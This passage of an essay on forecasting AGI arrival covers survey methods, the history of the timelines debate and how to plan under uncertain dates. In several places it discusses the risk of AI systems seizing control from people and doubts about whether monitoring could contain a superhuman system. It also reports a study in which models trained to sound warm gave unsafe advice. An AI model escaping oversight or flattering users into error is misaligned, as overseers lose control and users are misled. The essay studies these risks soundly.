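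Sarma and colleagues report that the framing of a question can move the estimate by ten to fifteen years even when the definition is fixed. Wording also affects answers about risk. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that the share of researchers giving at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction varied from 38% to 51% depending on how the question was worded. Adamczewski recommends replacing the single median year with a range that covers both tasks and occupations, which gives a much better idea of what the survey can support. His version gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

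### A share of votes reported as a probability

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. In the "slow" one, it is a useful assistant that rarely solves hard problems in new ways. The institute asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match for reality when the time came. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario.

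The institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers objected that a predicted share of votes is different from a probability. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that she will win.

An invented example shows how far apart the two numbers can be. Suppose that a panelist gives rapid progress a 10% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 15% to choose the rapid scenario anyway. Her expected share is:

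0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 15% = 22.5%

A colleague might give rapid progress a 30% chance, but expect only 60% of the panel to recognise it if it happens and 7% to choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. That colleague would expect 22.9% of the panel to choose rapid progress. Both forecasters would therefore answer "about 23%", although one thinks rapid progress is three times as likely as the other does.

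Readers also complained about the choice of scenarios. Even the slow scenario had AI handling about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots unloading dishwashers in some homes. Anyone who expected less progress still had to choose "slow". One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" was meant to cover outcomes beyond either end of the scale, and that asking about the panel's later judgement made it possible to reward accurate answers to a question with no objective test. The author agreed to add the missing qualification but still defended presenting the figures as probabilities. But by early December 2025 the institute had rewritten the result as a forecast of what 23% of panelists would say.

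The panel's AGI forecast of 2026 doesn't have this problem, because panelists gave an actual probability that a majority would recognise AGI.

### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and about 10% did in 2024. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues that such rates are normal for surveys sent to about 20,000 people, and notes that a similar survey of AI researchers had a response rate of only 4%. A low rate distorts the result only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. To limit this, her team pays participants, sends reminders and keeps the invitation vague. In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey.

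The team also checked who had not replied. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were somewhat less likely to take part, and those who did expected HLMI earlier than other respondents, so a representative sample would probably have given an earlier date. The shortage of researchers from leading AI companies may well have made the survey's date later too. The 421 volunteers in Epoch AI's scoring were more clearly self-selected, since most came through the social media posts and newsletter of AI Digest, the group that ran the survey. Three-quarters of the volunteers gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

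Expectations also vary with where people work. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff thought AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

Anthropic's staff have a financial interest in rapid progress, but this comparison can't show how much that interest matters, because they also know more about AI than the average adult, use it more effectively, and in many cases do work that AI is already good at. The institute's panel allows a fairer comparison because its members are all experts of some kind. In its first three rounds, computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from the AI industry gave much the same answers. Of 408 comparisons between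 these groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. But only about a quarter of the industry members worked for one of five leading AI companies, so the result is weak evidence about the people with the most to gain.

Company leaders have erred in the direction that suits their companies. But by Todd's count they were still more accurate than the superforecasters, perhaps because they see new models early. A reader who ignored their forecasts entirely would have had less accurate expectations.

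### What each method can bear

Sarma and colleagues review the main ways of forecasting AGI. (Language models wrote most of the first draft, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.) The researchers place most confidence in some of the inputs, because computing power follows the economics of hardware, investment reflects the bets of people with money at stake, and "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, have held fairly regularly.

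These inputs can support a forecast of how much computing power companies will have in two years. Forecasting when AGI will arrive also requires a guess about how much computing power it needs. The AI Futures Project originally based its guess for an automated coder on METR's task lengths. But *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that people disagree strongly about whether task length will grow ever faster as computing power increases, and that the answer can change the forecast enormously. Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to test such models as severely as they would test a climate model.

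Extending a benchmark trend is simpler, but AI systems often reach the top of a leading benchmark within two years, and test questions sometimes leak into the training data. Surveys show that opinion has moved and how widely it varies, but the wording effects make any particular year they give unreliable. Crowd forecasts can change as soon as news arrives, but too few questions in the field have been resolved to show whether people who say 50% are right half the time. Skill at predicting elections or wars may not help much with predicting AGI. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AGI even odds of arriving by 2081. In 2026, those on the institute's panel said 2047, assuming that it arrives this century. The definitions and the people differed, but such a large change in four years suggests that neither date deserves much confidence.

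Forecasts of AGI from surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues take some reassurance from this, since independent methods that agree are more convincing than any one of them. But these methods are not very independent, because the people who use them read one another's work and react to the same new AI models.

Grace calls AI Impacts' results rough estimates and sees little reason to think they are highly reliable. She argues that they are still worth collecting because a government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology is already acting on some view of the future, and the guesses of thousands of researchers are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision.

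## How did the question turn from whether AGI is possible to how to manage its risks?

The case for preparing early for AGI rests on three premises: AGI could do grave harm; the laws, institutions and technical methods that might prevent that harm need years of work before they are useful; and the chance that AGI arrives before they are ready is not negligible. Anyone who accepts all three should want the work to start now, even without a confident forecast of when AGI will arrive.

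A new AGI forecast changes only the timing premise in the argument for preparing now. If safeguards take twenty years to put in place, that premise depends on the probability that AGI arrives within twenty years, and someone whose median forecast is forty years away may still put that probability at 20%. A nearer date doesn't make AGI more dangerous or a treaty quicker to negotiate. The argument also assumes that people can do something useful now, and some of its best-known critics were disputing that assumption rather than the timing.

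### Early warnings about control

People worried about controlling thinking machines before anyone surveyed forecasts of when AGI would arrive. In 1951 Alan Turing expected thinking machines to quickly outstrip people and at some stage take control, as Muehlhauser (2012) records in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The mathematician I. J. Good (1965) then described how this might happen, starting from an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

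Gizmodo points out that people who quote this passage often leave out the proviso and the paper's opening sentence, in which Good wrote that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In his wording, the machine would also explain how to control it, which would leave people with much less to prepare in advance.

### Mars and the poll of Fellows

Fifty years later the best-known objection came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots* (2015), he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Mars might be overpopulated in hundreds of years, he said, but nobody could usefully work on the problem today. Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that Ng was still making the comparison.

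Ng thought evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, though he admitted that he didn't know. He also said he didn't know how to work on the problem productively. A shorter timeline would not answer that objection, but finding productive work to do would, and by 2017 researchers had published several agendas for AI safety research. His comparison to overpopulation on Mars is also weak because Mars would fill up slowly and visibly, while people who feared AGI thought it might arrive with little notice.

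Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to settle the matter with a survey. Müller and Bostrom's poll had included people at a conference on AGI, who replied at about twice the overall rate and expected human-level machines sooner than other respondents. Etzioni asked a more conventional group, 193 Fellows of the AAAI, when "we will achieve Superintelligence". According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 replied. None chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose "never". Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that most experts did not see a threat.

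The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016). They wrote that Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, although he was worried about the risk. Bostrom had never claimed that superintelligence was close, and he suspected that the medians in his own surveys were too early. Etzioni had not asked anyone about danger, but in Bostrom's survey of the most cited AI researchers, more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

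Dafoe and Russell asked whether we should ignore a catastrophe because most experts think it is more than 25 years away. By that logic, they wrote, we should ignore climate change too. The comparison works as a reply to Etzioni because it shows that a threat's being far off is not enough reason to delay action. It doesn't show that AGI is dangerous, and the evidence that climate change causes harm was far stronger than the evidence that AGI, which nobody had built, would do so.

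A more basic flaw in Etzioni's poll was that it could not measure how likely the Fellows thought an early arrival was. A Fellow who gave superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving within 25 years would have chosen "more than 25 years", and so would a Fellow who gave it a 0.1% chance.

AI Impacts did ask for probabilities in its first survey, also in 2016. The combined answer gave HLMI about a 10% chance of arriving within nine years. HLMI is a lower bar than superintelligence, and the survey's wording problems affect this number as much as the others. But a 10% chance is hard to call negligible when a new research field or an international treaty can easily take longer than nine years to establish. The nine years ended in 2025 without HLMI, an outcome the forecast had given about a 90% chance.

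The early end of the forecast then moved surprisingly little. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 10% year of 2029 in the 2022 survey and 2027 in the 2023 survey, both later than the 2025 in the original survey. The median moved much further and got most of the attention, but the case for early preparation depends more on the 10% year, and researchers' estimates already supported that case in 2016.

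### Waiting for a warning

A sceptic could accept all this and still prefer to wait for a clear sign that AGI was coming. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought no such sign would appear. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) starts with a 1968 experiment in which smoke drifted into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but that people can leave without looking foolish because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected that people would be able to dispute every sign of AGI short of AGI itself.

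Yudkowsky notes that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and the two of them flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. But these cases are hand-picked, and a critic could point to fusion power, which people have been predicting is decades away for decades. Yudkowsky accepts that people who say "fifty years" are sometimes right, but argues that not knowing how to build something feels much the same whether it is fifty years away or two.

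One of his readers compared this to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is always twenty more rolls, even just before the roll that ends it. If each roll stands for a year, the chance of a 1 within nine years is:

1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 37%

A person can correctly say that AGI is "about twenty years away on average" and still have good reason to prepare for it to arrive within ten.

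Yudkowsky also doubted that confident sceptics had any model of future progress. At a conference where most of a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named scoring highly on Winograd schemas, sentences in which working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense. AI was then getting 50–60% of these right, and the panellist was confident it would not reach 80–90%. Within months a paper reported about 70%.

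To answer people who said nothing could be done yet, he borrowed an example from Russell. If astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, nobody would just wait. Anyone who did want to wait should at least be able to say what work should start, and when.

*New article from Oren Etzioni*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the "canaries" Etzioni proposed in 2020, developments that would warn of AGI as a dying canary warns miners of gas. They include fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and limited versions of the Turing test such as Winograd schemas. He thought there would be ample time to design off switches once a canary collapsed. Heruled out preparing earlier for a very unlikely disaster as a case of Pascal's wager, in which a large enough stake justifies acting on any probability, however small. *New article from Oren Etzioni* replies that both claims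 depend on the numbers, because a 10% chance is nothing like Pascal's wager and "ample time" assumes a long gap between the canary and AGI.

Etzioni's canaries have not worked well as an alarm. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), co-written by the prominent sceptic Gary Marcus, reports that AI systems had passed 90% accuracy on the challenge by 2019, the year before Etzioni's article. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. Neither development led to agreement that AGI was near. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) suggest having experts map in advance how milestones depend on one another. That would make it harder to dismiss a milestone once it was reached, though the experts could still disagree about the map.

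Yudkowsky was right that signs of AGI's approach would remain open to dispute. He was probably too pessimistic in expecting embarrassment to keep people from saying that AGI was ten years off until very near the end, since company leaders have been saying it for years.

### Hinton, Bengio and the new meaning of "long"

Discussing AGI became much less embarrassing in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped start the AI boom, left Google that May to speak freely about the dangers. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He soon gave a new estimate of 5 to 20 years "without much confidence", adding that nobody really knows, "which is why we should worry now". He changed his mind partly because many copies of a digital model can each learn something different and then share all of it, which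 brains can't do.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that he too had revised his estimate. He had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could arrive within a few years or a couple of decades. He was most worried that it could arrive within five years, because countries would need longer than that to put protections in place.

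Both men had changed their minds mainly about timing. That is good evidence that the new systems surprised informed people, but weaker evidence about danger, which neither system had demonstrated on anything like the scale they feared. Yann LeCun, the third winner of the same Turing Award, saw the same systems and disagreed. Still, it had become much harder to dismiss the worry as one that only outsiders held. Later that May, hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but gave no date for it.

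By 2025, the labels "short" and "long" no longer fit forecasts of advanced AI as they once had. In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (Toner, 2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, recalled that before ChatGPT a "short" timeline meant a real chance of very advanced AI within 10 or 20 years. People with "long" timelines replied that there was no evidence it would arrive in the next 30, and that attention should go to bias, surveillance and poor working conditions. She thought the disagreement had been perfectly sensible.

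Ord's examples in Forethought show how far both sides of the timelines debate had moved. In early 2025, Amodei thought it almost certain that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses" would exist by 2030. Erdil, on the long-timelines side, had a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. That would once have counted as a short timeline, and it is still early enough to justify starting work on safeguards now if they take twenty years. Toner put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks human-level AI is extremely unlikely within twenty years.

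Some of Toner's readers disagreed. One commented on her site that the burden of proof still lay with those who expect AGI soon, citing the AAAI survey on current approaches. Another wrote that timelines had shortened only in tech circles. When someone asked a room of computational physicists whether AI would soon replace them, they laughed and said "not in our lifetimes". The physicists may know better than AI researchers how hard physics is. But the median forecast in the AI Impacts surveys has moved earlier too, so the change isn't confined to a few companies.

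### The sceptics of current methods

LeCun has long accepted that human-level AI will raise serious issues. Readers discussing *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* reported that LeCun's early position was that people should talk about the risk but not act on it yet, because human-level AI was not near. In 2024 he said it would take at least a decade and "probably much more". He would expect it in five to ten years only if every plan worked, which he thought almost certain not to happen. His objection is that language models learn mostly from text, which he doesn't think can give them a working model of the physical world or the ability to plan in it.

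LeCun has also questioned whether early safety work can achieve much. In 2024 he compared the urgent search for ways to control superhuman AI to trying in 1925 to make long-haul jets safe, before anyone had invented the jet engine. Engineers did make aircraft safe by improving real designs, often after crashes. But the people he was answering believe that there might be no second attempt with a superhuman system. His case for waiting therefore depends on whether people could recover from an early failure.

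Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that neural networks remain unreliable on problems unlike their training data and need to be combined with explicit symbolic reasoning. Models have improved enormously since then, so the title now looks wrong, although people still often complain that the models are unreliable. Unlike most of Yudkowsky's panel, he was willing to say what AI would not do. In 2022 he named five feats, including cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen and reliably writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert, and offered to bet that AI would manage fewer than three of them by 2029. A year later he urged the US Senate to regulate AI and called for an international agency. He wants early regulation even though he expects AGI to arrive late, largely because today's unreliable systems already do harm.

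In *Will AI kill us all*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) accepts that AI has achieved a great deal in mathematics and will increasingly outperform people at tasks we treat as measures of intelligence. But he argues that a system trained towards a human-supplied goal has not shown that it can invent a new framework such as calculus or general relativity. He also does not think that AI improving parts of itself under human direction amounts to a self-sustaining process. He compares it to the search for the origin of life, where chemists can make many of the components of a cell but cannot assemble them into a living cell.

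Klainerman wrote in October, before METR published its findings about Anthropic. Those findings weaken his case somewhat, because they suggest AI was already speeding up AI research substantially. They don't refute it, since people at Anthropic were still directing the work.

### AI as normal technology

The most developed alternative comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge. Like Sarma and colleagues, they treat invention, deployment and wide effects as separate stages, and they add that the need for safety slows adoption in high-stakes work. Their example is a sepsis-prediction tool that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it, the kind of failure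 that gives hospitals good reason to move slowly.

They also deny that intelligence alone brings control over the world. A very capable system still needs access to money, machines and networks, and people can limit that access, monitor what the system does and shut it off. This challenges the premise about harm as well as the one about timing.

Narayanan and Kapoor propose a policy of resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to absorb harm from AI and recover from it. Governments would protect whistleblowers, hire people who understand the technology, strengthen defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases whether or not AI is behind them, and require companies to report incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose "nonproliferation", which would restrict powerful AI to a few approved organisations. They argue that it would concentrate power, leave fewer people able to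 build defences, and make each approved organisation a single point of failure. If AI is a normal technology, a policy designed for superintelligence could make the world less safe.

The AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), arguing mainly that slow adoption by hospitals doesn't slow AI down inside the companies that build it. A company can use a new model for its own research the day it is ready. METR's later findings strengthen this objection. The project also doubts that monitoring and restricted access would work against a system much cleverer than the people monitoring it.

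Some people who take extinction seriously support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption will be slow. Ord told the interviewer Wiblin that a superintelligence might at first resemble an exceptionally bright graduate, and could need six months to twenty years to reach senior-level competence, depending on the job. That is a good reason to expect slow economic change. It is less reassuring about hacking or AI research, where a system can practise very quickly inside a computer and doesn't need an employer to trust it.

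The two camps later set out their shared views in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Both accept that AI will remain a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived and came into use in the near future. They also both support transparency, outside audits and more expertise in government, so work on these measures could begin at once despite their dispute over timing.

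### Has anyone settled whether AGI is possible?

Some people still think AGI is impossible. A quarter of the Fellows in Etzioni's poll answered "never" to superintelligence, and Klainerman doubts that a physical account of the brain can fully explain the mind. But most forecasters define AGI by what a system can do, so Klainerman could be right about the mind and a machine could still do nearly all cognitive work. Whether today's methods can produce such a machine is another open question, though recent progress has made it more likely that they can.

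Participants in the debate have mostly set aside the question of whether AGI is possible. I think this was justified, because the lead-time argument requires only some probability that AGI will be built. How high that probability must be depends on the measure being proposed. Incident reporting takes little effort and is useful even if AGI never arrives, so a 10% chance is more than enough to justify it. A long halt to AI development would sacrifice a great deal if AGI were impossible or a century away, so anyone who proposes one must still address whether AGI can be built, and how soon.

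## What should be done differently if AGI is near, far or of unknown date?

The sooner AGI arrives, the stronger the case for plans that work quickly over plans that take years to work but achieve more in the end. Since nobody knows the date, a planner has to consider how well each plan would do across all the dates on which AGI might arrive.

### Weighing a plan across dates

The usual rule multiplies two numbers for each possible date. One is the probability that AGI arrives then. The other is the plan's leverage, meaning how much good the effort does if AGI arrives then. The plan's value is the sum of the products:

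value of a plan = sum over all dates of (probability of the date × leverage at that date)

In a hypothetical case, a small foundation can pay for only one of two plans. The first is a safeguard that AI companies could install within a year, such as closer monitoring of their models. The second is a campaign for an international treaty, which would take at least five years to negotiate. The foundation scores each plan's leverage from 0 to 10 and assumes that AGI will arrive eventually.

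| AGI arrives | Safeguard's leverage | Treaty's leverage | Far forecast | Near forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 6 | 0 | 10% | 50% |
| In 5 to 15 years | 2 | 5 | 30% | 30% |
| After 15 years | 1 | 6 | 60% | 20% |

The safeguard's score falls over time because companies will replace the systems it was designed for. On the far forecast, the treaty is much the better plan:

safeguard: 0.1 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8
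treaty: 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.6 × 6 = 5.1

On the near forecast, the safeguard wins by 3.8 to 2.7, so the change of forecast reverses the ranking.

If the chance of arrival within five years rises from 10% to only 30%, with the extra probability coming from the last row, the treaty still wins by 3.9 to 2.8. The two plans score the same when that chance reaches 40%. Moving the forecast from 2070 to 2050 makes no difference, because both dates are in the last row. The result also depends on how highly the treaty scores. If it scored 8 in both later periods, it would win even on the near forecast, by 4.0 to 3.8.

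The rule ranks plans for the next bit of money or effort. Leverage usually falls as more people do the same thing, so a large funder would probably fund some of both.

### Which dates offer the most leverage?

The scores in the example are made up, and real ones are hard to estimate. People who work on AI risk often argue that early dates offer the most leverage, because few others will have had time to work on the problem and because the risk of AI systems seizing control from people is higher. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough research note from January 2026, disputes this. It compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development.

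If AGI arrives by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will probably have built it, and the world will look much as it does now, with few governments using AI widely and no binding international agreement on it. People working on AI safety may be rich from their investments in AI companies but unable to spend most of the money in time. By 2035, China might be ahead, especially if it makes its own advanced chips, and other companies may have overtaken today's leaders. Governments and businesses will have had a decade to get used to AI. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. If AGI arrives that late, AI would probably improve more slowly after automating its own research, which would give people more time to use human-level AI for safety work before superintelligence arrives.

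The note then separates two ways of doing good:

takeover impact = reduction in the risk of AI takeover × value of the future without a takeover
trajectory impact = increase in the value of that future × probability of avoiding a takeover

Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if people would go on to use their freedom well. Likewise, the more likely people are to stay in control, the more it is worth working to improve the future, for instance by making it harder for a small group to stage a coup with AI.

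Two contributors, whom the note calls Mia and Will, estimated how good a future without a takeover would be. For each date, they each multiplied four probabilities: that no group of fewer than about 20 people ends up controlling nearly all the world's resources, that no other catastrophe such as a great war or an engineered pandemic occurs, that people with good enough values hold some of the power, and that those people then avoid serious mistakes in working out what they want and bargaining with others. A score of 1 means a future close to the best possible.

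| Full automation by the end of | Mia's value | Will's value |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Both gave 2035 the highest value, roughly 30–50% above 2027 and 55–90% above 2045. They rated 2027 lower mainly because a sudden leap in AI could concentrate power in very few hands, and 2045 lower mainly because authoritarian governments, above all China's, would have more influence.

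A researcher who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. The note deliberately leaves out how likely each scenario is, which must be included to apply the planning rule. Someone who thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027 would need a cut about twice that size in the 2027 scenario, between 2.6 and 3.1 points.

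Forethought advises researchers and policy specialists who already know the field and can start immediately to concentrate on early dates. They may well be able to contribute enough before a 2027 arrival to justify that focus, because skilled people will be scarcer than money if time is short. It advises funders to look closer to 2035, since new projects would struggle to absorb tens of billions of dollars within two years and money can grow in the meantime. The effective altruism movement, which funds much of this work, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, its resources would multiply by between two and six over eight years. If funders can hire human-level AI researchers by then, they could also expand a project much faster than by recruiting people.

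People trying to improve the future after a successful transition should tentatively plan for dates nearer 2045, because society is probably more likely to avoid a takeover if it has longer to prepare. It is less certain that improvements will be easier by then. Knowledge will have advanced, but people in AI safety now have close ties to the leading companies and may lose that influence if governments or Chinese companies take over AI development. The current approach to AI may also be unusually safe, since models learn a good deal about human values from human writing.

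Some choices depend more directly on when AGI arrives. Teaching school pupils about AI risk can do little by 2027 but could produce many researchers by 2045. Supporting a candidate for a junior political office makes more sense if she has ten years to rise to a senior one. Detailed plans that rely on existing safety techniques are most useful if AGI is near.

The numbers behind this advice are extremely speculative. The authors describe several of them as "illegible guesses" and say they could easily have put the short timeline first on another day. Mia's estimate for 2027 is nearly five times Will's, mostly because she puts the chance that people with good enough values hold power at 57% and he puts it at 16%. Her four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the 0.14 she reports. Correcting this would cut the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75%.

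Two assumptions are even more debatable. The calculation assigns almost no value to futures that are good but far from the best possible, though many people would be delighted with one. Both contributors also estimate, without offering evidence, that the chance of extreme concentration of power is about 50% if China dominates AI, far above their figures for the United States. A reader who thinks the two countries' risks are closer would have less reason to prefer 2035 to 2045. I would keep the distinction between the two kinds of impact and put very little weight on the percentages. The authors also consider the distinction more important than their estimates.

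The leverage of the 2027 scenario has probably fallen since January, because much of the time to prepare for it has passed. An eighteen-month project could have finished before the end of 2027 if it had started in January, but not if it starts now. Anyone who now thinks 2027 more likely should therefore raise its probability in the planning rule but lower its leverage.

### Ord's case for a mixed portfolio

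In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord considers the whole range of possible dates and warns policymakers against two mistakes. The first is to use disagreement among experts as a reason to pick whichever date is convenient. He compares this to a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as if it won't because experts also consider that credible. The second is to wait until the date is certain. Ord thinks the uncertainty will probably last until AGI is almost here, when only the bluntest and least effective responses will remain.

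He recommends hedging, which means putting somewhat more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared then and extra preparation would make more difference. He thinks governments, universities and civil society do too little of this. People who already work on AI risk may be doing too much, to the point of betting on an early date, though he admits he can't see everything they are working on.

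Ord defends slow projects with a simple calculation. A book takes about five years to have an effect, from the start of planning to readers acting on it. He puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within five years at about one in five. If the book is useless in that case and otherwise as valuable as he hoped, it keeps 80% of its expected value. When he began *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, he worried that AGI might be too close for it to matter, but he has since met many people who entered the field because of it. In 2009 he also helped to found Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. It now has more than 10,000 members, so its effect is far larger than his own donations could have been.

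Both examples are successes that Ord remembers well, and many books and organisations achieve very little. The 80% figure also depends on his forecast. Someone who gives AGI even odds of arriving within five years would halve the book's value. But a person's best option is often several times better than the second best, and a project that starts out three times as valuable is still better after losing half its value. Ord guesses that an option taking five to ten years to pay off, if it looked best before considering timelines, would remain best about half the time. The share isn't higher partly because few people work on AI safety today, which gives quick work done now an extra advantage.

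If AGI arrives later, it will also arrive in a different world. By 2035, the United States will have had at least one new president, today's leading AI companies may have gone bankrupt in a crash, and unemployment caused by AI may have made strict regulation popular. Ord therefore advises people planning for later dates to rely less on the details of today's politics and to compromise less to please whoever is in charge now. He also wants them to avoid claims that would discredit them if AGI came late. This advice is hard to reconcile with hedging against an early arrival, because a loud public warning about 2027 could be valuable if AGI arrives then but would make the same people harder to believe in 2035.

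### Companies or legislatures?

Some people who expect AGI within a few years conclude that they should try to influence companies instead of laws. If AGI is five years away, one of today's companies will probably build it, because newcomers would need years to acquire the expertise. There are few such companies, and some of their leaders already worry about the risks. A company can also change its rules in weeks, while a strong law usually requires public opinion to shift first. If AGI is twenty years away, there will be many more companies and perhaps government projects too. Persuading them one by one would be much less effective, and legislatures would have time to act.

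The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. A law can also fall behind the technology. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, but developers can now improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers questions, which such a threshold doesn't count.

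A serious objection to relying on companies, though, is that they may be quicker to change their minds, even if they are also quicker to persuade in the short term. A company that delays a model for extra tests may lose customers to a less careful rival, and this pressure is probably strongest when AGI seems close. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes an argument that investors and suppliers of computing power won't tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns, so even a company founded to be careful has to behave much like any other.

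Legislatures have also moved faster than the argument implies. Anthropic published the first company framework for catastrophic AI risks in September 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one by December 2025, and by then California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice covered the same subject. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for regulation. If so, work inside companies can make a law quicker to write, and someone who expects AGI soon doesn't have to choose between company work and legislation. Governments can also influence AI without passing a law, through what they fund and buy.

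A related argument is that short timelines justify riskier plans. Suppose a funder wants a new safety organisation to exist but has found only mediocre founders. If AGI is twenty years away, the funder could wait two years for better ones, but if it is five years away, it may be wise to start now. However, people may treat their median date as a deadline and take gambles that would do lasting damage if AGI came later. A gamble that helps only if AGI arrives before 2030 has to do enough good in that case to outweigh the harm it would do if AGI arrived later. Nobody can prepare for every date at once, so individuals can reasonably specialise in one period, but large funders should consider the whole distribution of possible dates.

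### The evidence dilemma

Even a government that wants to act early may not know what to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their risks and about what reduces them arrives slowly. A government that acts too soon may entrench a rule that doesn't work or does harm, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may act only after serious harm has occurred.

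The evidence comes slowly for several reasons. Researchers often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer, and companies keep much of what they know about their training data and internal tests private. Tests can also miss what happens in real use. In one study, language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

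A nearer AGI date makes the dilemma worse, because a three-year study still takes three years. Waiting becomes riskier, but that doesn't make it any wiser to act early on a bad idea. The best response is probably to begin with measures that are cheap, easy to reverse and likely to produce evidence. Incident reports, safety disclosures and whistleblower protection all help governments learn more about the risks, and China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce such measures.

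The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting that reached a similar view. About 80 people from government, industry, universities and security institutions met at the US Capitol in September 2025. They disagreed widely about timelines but agreed much more about "no-regrets" actions, which would be useful whatever the date. After the meeting, the federation listed options including government teams able to test advanced AI independently, war games about losing control of it, channels for companies to share warnings, and a coordinating centre modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center.

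Calling a new centre "no regrets" is a little generous, since it costs money and takes skilled staff from other work. The federation also held the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so the guests were probably more worried than most officials. But a government would benefit in both 2027 and 2045 from being able to test AI systems itself, and very few of the larger proposals would be useful at both dates.

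### Commitments that wait for a capability

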